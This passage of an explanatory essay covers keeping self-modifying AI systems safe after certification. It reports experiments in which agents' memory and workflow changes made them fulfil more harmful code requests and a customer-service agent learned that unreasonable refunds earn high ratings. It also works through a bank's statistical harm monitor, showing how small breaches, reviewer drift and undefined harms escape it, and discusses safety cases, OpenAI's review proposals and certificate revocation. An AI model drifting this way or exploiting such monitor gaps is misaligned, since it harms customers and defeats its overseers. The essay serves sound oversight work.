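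Memory is the easiest trigger to miss because the agent adds to it during ordinary work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from experience. In two of its experiments, the language model's weights stayed fixed and only the material around the model changed.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked on software repair tasks for three rounds and recorded strategies that had worked. In the workflow experiment, the program AFlow searched for a better sequence of steps for writing code over 20 rounds. Shao and colleagues then gave both systems requests for harmful code and compared their answers with the ones from before the changes.

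| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The fall in refusals overstates the practical damage from memory, because after the change a quarter of requests led neither to a refusal nor to a successful attack. The workflow result is troubling because the new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and picked the best, much like the improvement the Darwin Gödel Machine made to itself. On harmful requests, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one.

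In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven language models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote the 40 cases so that a shortcut had earned good feedback. The models followed the shortcut against the interests of the customer or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the records. Because the researchers chose the records, the 71.8% measures how easily memory can mislead a model but not how often a working agent would collect such memories.

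They also let a customer service agent collect its own memories over 100 simulated conversations. The agent's safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The timing means little, because this was one scenario with ten test questions at each checkpoint. But models that retrained themselves declined gradually. A sudden collapse is harder to catch with a scheduled audit, because the audit could take place the day before.

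The paper's figures on tools are weaker evidence of drift. Agents that built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one behaved unsafely in 65.5% of trials, but there was no earlier, safer state to compare them with.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself cut the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the workflow, adding a safety reminder to the selecting step cut the share from 83.1% to 77.5%.

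Later work by Pu and colleagues also reports that accumulated experience can weaken safety, citing Zhao and colleagues (2026). They add that studies of systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure mostly measure gains in ability and seldom check whether safety limits still hold. Shao and colleagues tested their agents on benchmarks and with simulated customers, so the bank can't use the rates they found to predict its own generator's drift and has to measure that drift itself.

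### Monitoring the harm rate

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the share of misleading drafts has risen from the certified 1% to 3%. Every day its reviewers check 20 drafts, picked at random from those released, and update a running score that starts at 1:

- For a harmful draft, they multiply the score by 3, because such a draft is three times as likely at a rate of 3% as at 1%.
- For a harmless draft, they multiply it by 0.98, because 97% divided by 99% is about 0.98.
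- If the score reaches 20, they raise the alarm.

Two harmful drafts among the first 50 leave the score at 3² × 0.98⁴⁸, or about 3.4. Four would raise it to about 32 and trigger the alarm.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1. The score is then an e-value, like the gambler's wealth in the tests for accepting changes, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The actual chance is about 3.5%, because the last harmful draft usually raises the score well above 20. Rounding the second factor up to 0.98 makes the average slightly more than 1, but the chance of a false alarm stays below 5%.

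If the true rate is 3%, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per draft. The alarm is at ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so a first estimate is 3.00/0.0132, or roughly 230 drafts. Allowing for the overshoot raises the average to just over 250, which takes nearly 13 days. If the certificate's 20,000 drafts are spread evenly over its three months, the generator releases about 2,800 drafts in that time, and some 80 of them are harmful.

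The monitor is less sensitive to smaller breaches. The score tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 1.8%, so a generator that misinforms 1.5% of customers exceeds the certificate's 1% limit but may never trigger an alarm. The settlement offers described earlier break that limit when they make up 9.1% of drafts, but the score would tend to rise only once they passed about 17%.

A long safe period also makes the monitor slower to detect a later rise in harm. After 1,000 drafts at a harm rate of 0.1%, the score is typically about 5 billionths. If the agent then failed as suddenly as the refund agent did, and its harm rate jumped to 3%, the alarm would take about 1,700 more drafts to go off. To shorten this delay, the bank can start a new score each month. With three scores over the three months, raising the alarm level from 20 to 60 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%.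 The monitor then takes about 340 drafts to detect a harm rate of 3% that begins at the start of a month.

Adjustments of this kind don't help with harm that nobody has defined. The bank's reviewers count drafts that misinform customers about their rights. If the generator learned to offer refunds nobody had asked for, or to describe the appeals process accurately but in a tone that discouraged people from using it, the reviewers would mark those drafts as harmless. Each one would multiply the score by 0.98, so the score would become more reassuring as the generator wrote more of them. To find such problems, somebody has to read a few random drafts without a checklist and follow up complaints that fit none of the bank's categories.

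### Safety cases that change with the evidence

The monitor's score supports only part of the certificate. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, can connect the score to the rest. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Kapusta and colleagues treat the safety case as something to maintain for as long as the system operates, with a written plan for monitoring, modifications, incidents and reassessment.

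For the bank, the main claim is that at most 1% of drafts mislead customers. The smaller claims under it are that Generator 3.1 passed its fixed tests, that unfamiliar drafts stay under their cap, and that the monthly score has not reached its alarm level. A separate claim is that the generator can't contact customers. Each claim needs a date, its evidence, a list of the components it depends on, and a result that would invalidate it. When the vendor replaces the language model, the auditor reopens every claim that depends on the model. The claim about contacting customers can stand, because the bank enforces that limit with permissions outside the model.

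The same flexibility lets a developer save a failing case by weakening its claim. If the measured harm rate is 2%, the bank could raise the limit to 3%, and its argument would fit the evidence again. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, the research agenda for robots and vehicles, advises developers to number each version of the specifications for a system's components, and to update them along with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from use. Numbered versions would show that the bank had changed the limit, but someone would still have to decide whether the bank was entitled to change it.

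Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. A safety engineer starts by defining the boundary between the system and its environment, and the conditions in which the system will operate. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. The boundary is already hard to define for self-modifying agents. A script that an agent writes today is an output, but it becomes part of the system if the agent adopts it as a tool tomorrow. The bank can avoid this difficulty by fixing which files count as the generator, but the developer of a new frontier model may not know what the model will be able to do.

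### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

The best-known attempt to apply safety cases to systems that are still changing is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Because the requirement applies to continuing a run, a developer allowed to start one is not automatically allowed to finish it.

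In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi outlines what the documentation should cover. The technical part includes containment, monitoring, reviews of training tasks and graders, and tests for models that game their evaluations. The operational part covers written dissents, audits, the ability to pause or roll back a run, and a complete account of the remaining risks. After a misalignment incident, the developer should look for the root cause and publish its findings.

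The company's own senior managers would judge each case. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each reviewer could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time. This rule is well designed because permission lapses even when everyone who could withdraw it is busy or reluctant. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as grading other models. This requires the same kind of records as quarantining a lineage.

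Three executives with veto power have limited independence when they all work for a company that wants the run to succeed. Thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He considers the proposal far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of it would make a sufficient case for a very advanced system.

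OpenAI's stated practice is narrower than its proposal. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that it prepares safety cases before runs it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before external release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

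According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI examining, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A four-month visit is also closer to a periodic audit than to continuous oversight.

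### Revocation or periodic recertification

*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes publicly logged certificates that would permit a system to operate until a set date but could lapse sooner. An authority could suspend or revoke a certificate if it found faulty evidence, a serious incident occurred, a change went beyond the approved scope, or a regulator raised its thresholds. A system would lose its authorisation automatically if its risk or audit scores fell below the legal minimum. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each end the authorisation independently.

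The proposal comes from a single author, reports no trial and gives no cost figures. In the bank example, a quarterly auditor must check 299 drafts to support a claim of "under 1%", which would take roughly 50 hours at ten minutes per draft.

| | Quarterly recertification | Daily monitoring with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts checked in three months | 299 | 1,840 |
| Checking time | About 50 hours | About 307 hours |
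| Harmful drafts released if the rate rises to 3% just after the start | Up to 600 | About 80 |
| Likely judge | An outside auditor | The bank's own reviewers |

Monitoring takes six times as much work and prevents about 520 harmful drafts, or roughly one for every half hour of extra checking. The extra work is worthwhile if a misleading letter could lead to somebody losing their home, but not if the worst result is a second phone call. The comparison also assumes that somebody acts on the alarm at once. Revoking the certificate requires a safe way to stop using the system, which exists here because clerks can write the letters themselves. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load, so its certificate should specify how it will stop safely.

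Giving several bodies the power to revoke a certificate makes it harder for a developer to pressure them all, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If three bodies each ran a monitor on separate samples, and each monitor had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one body would wrongly stop the system would be about 14%.

Independence matters most in judging individual cases, because small changes in judgement greatly affect the score. Suppose the true harm rate is 3%, but reviewers have become used to the generator's style and now pass a third of the harmful drafts. They record a rate of 2%, and the average number of drafts before an alarm rises from just over 250 to more than 1,500. If they pass half of the harmful drafts, there will probably never be an alarm. An update to a language model used as the judge could shift its judgements in the same way. Pu and colleagues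 warn that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures.

Policies can drift too. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), describes OpenAI's later proposal for shared capability thresholds, at which every developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate. The thresholds could change as confidence in safety techniques grew, and OpenAI left open who would enforce them. Its preferred measure combines perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Changing a threshold may be justified,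 but if the developer supplies both the measurements and the reasons for the change, nobody else can tell whether safety has improved or the standard has become weaker.

The bank can guard against such drift by keeping 200 drafts, half of them harmful, that outside experts labelled when the certificate began. Each week it can mix a few into the reviewers' work without telling them. The auditor should hold the answers. If reviewers who caught 95 of the 100 harmful drafts in November catch only 70 in January, the monitor's recent scores are unreliable, however low they are. The set contains only harms recognised at the start, so at each expiry date the auditor should add newly discovered kinds of harm and keep the old drafts for comparison. If the bank also wants to change its definition of harm, the next certificate should state the old and new definitions and give the harm rate under both.
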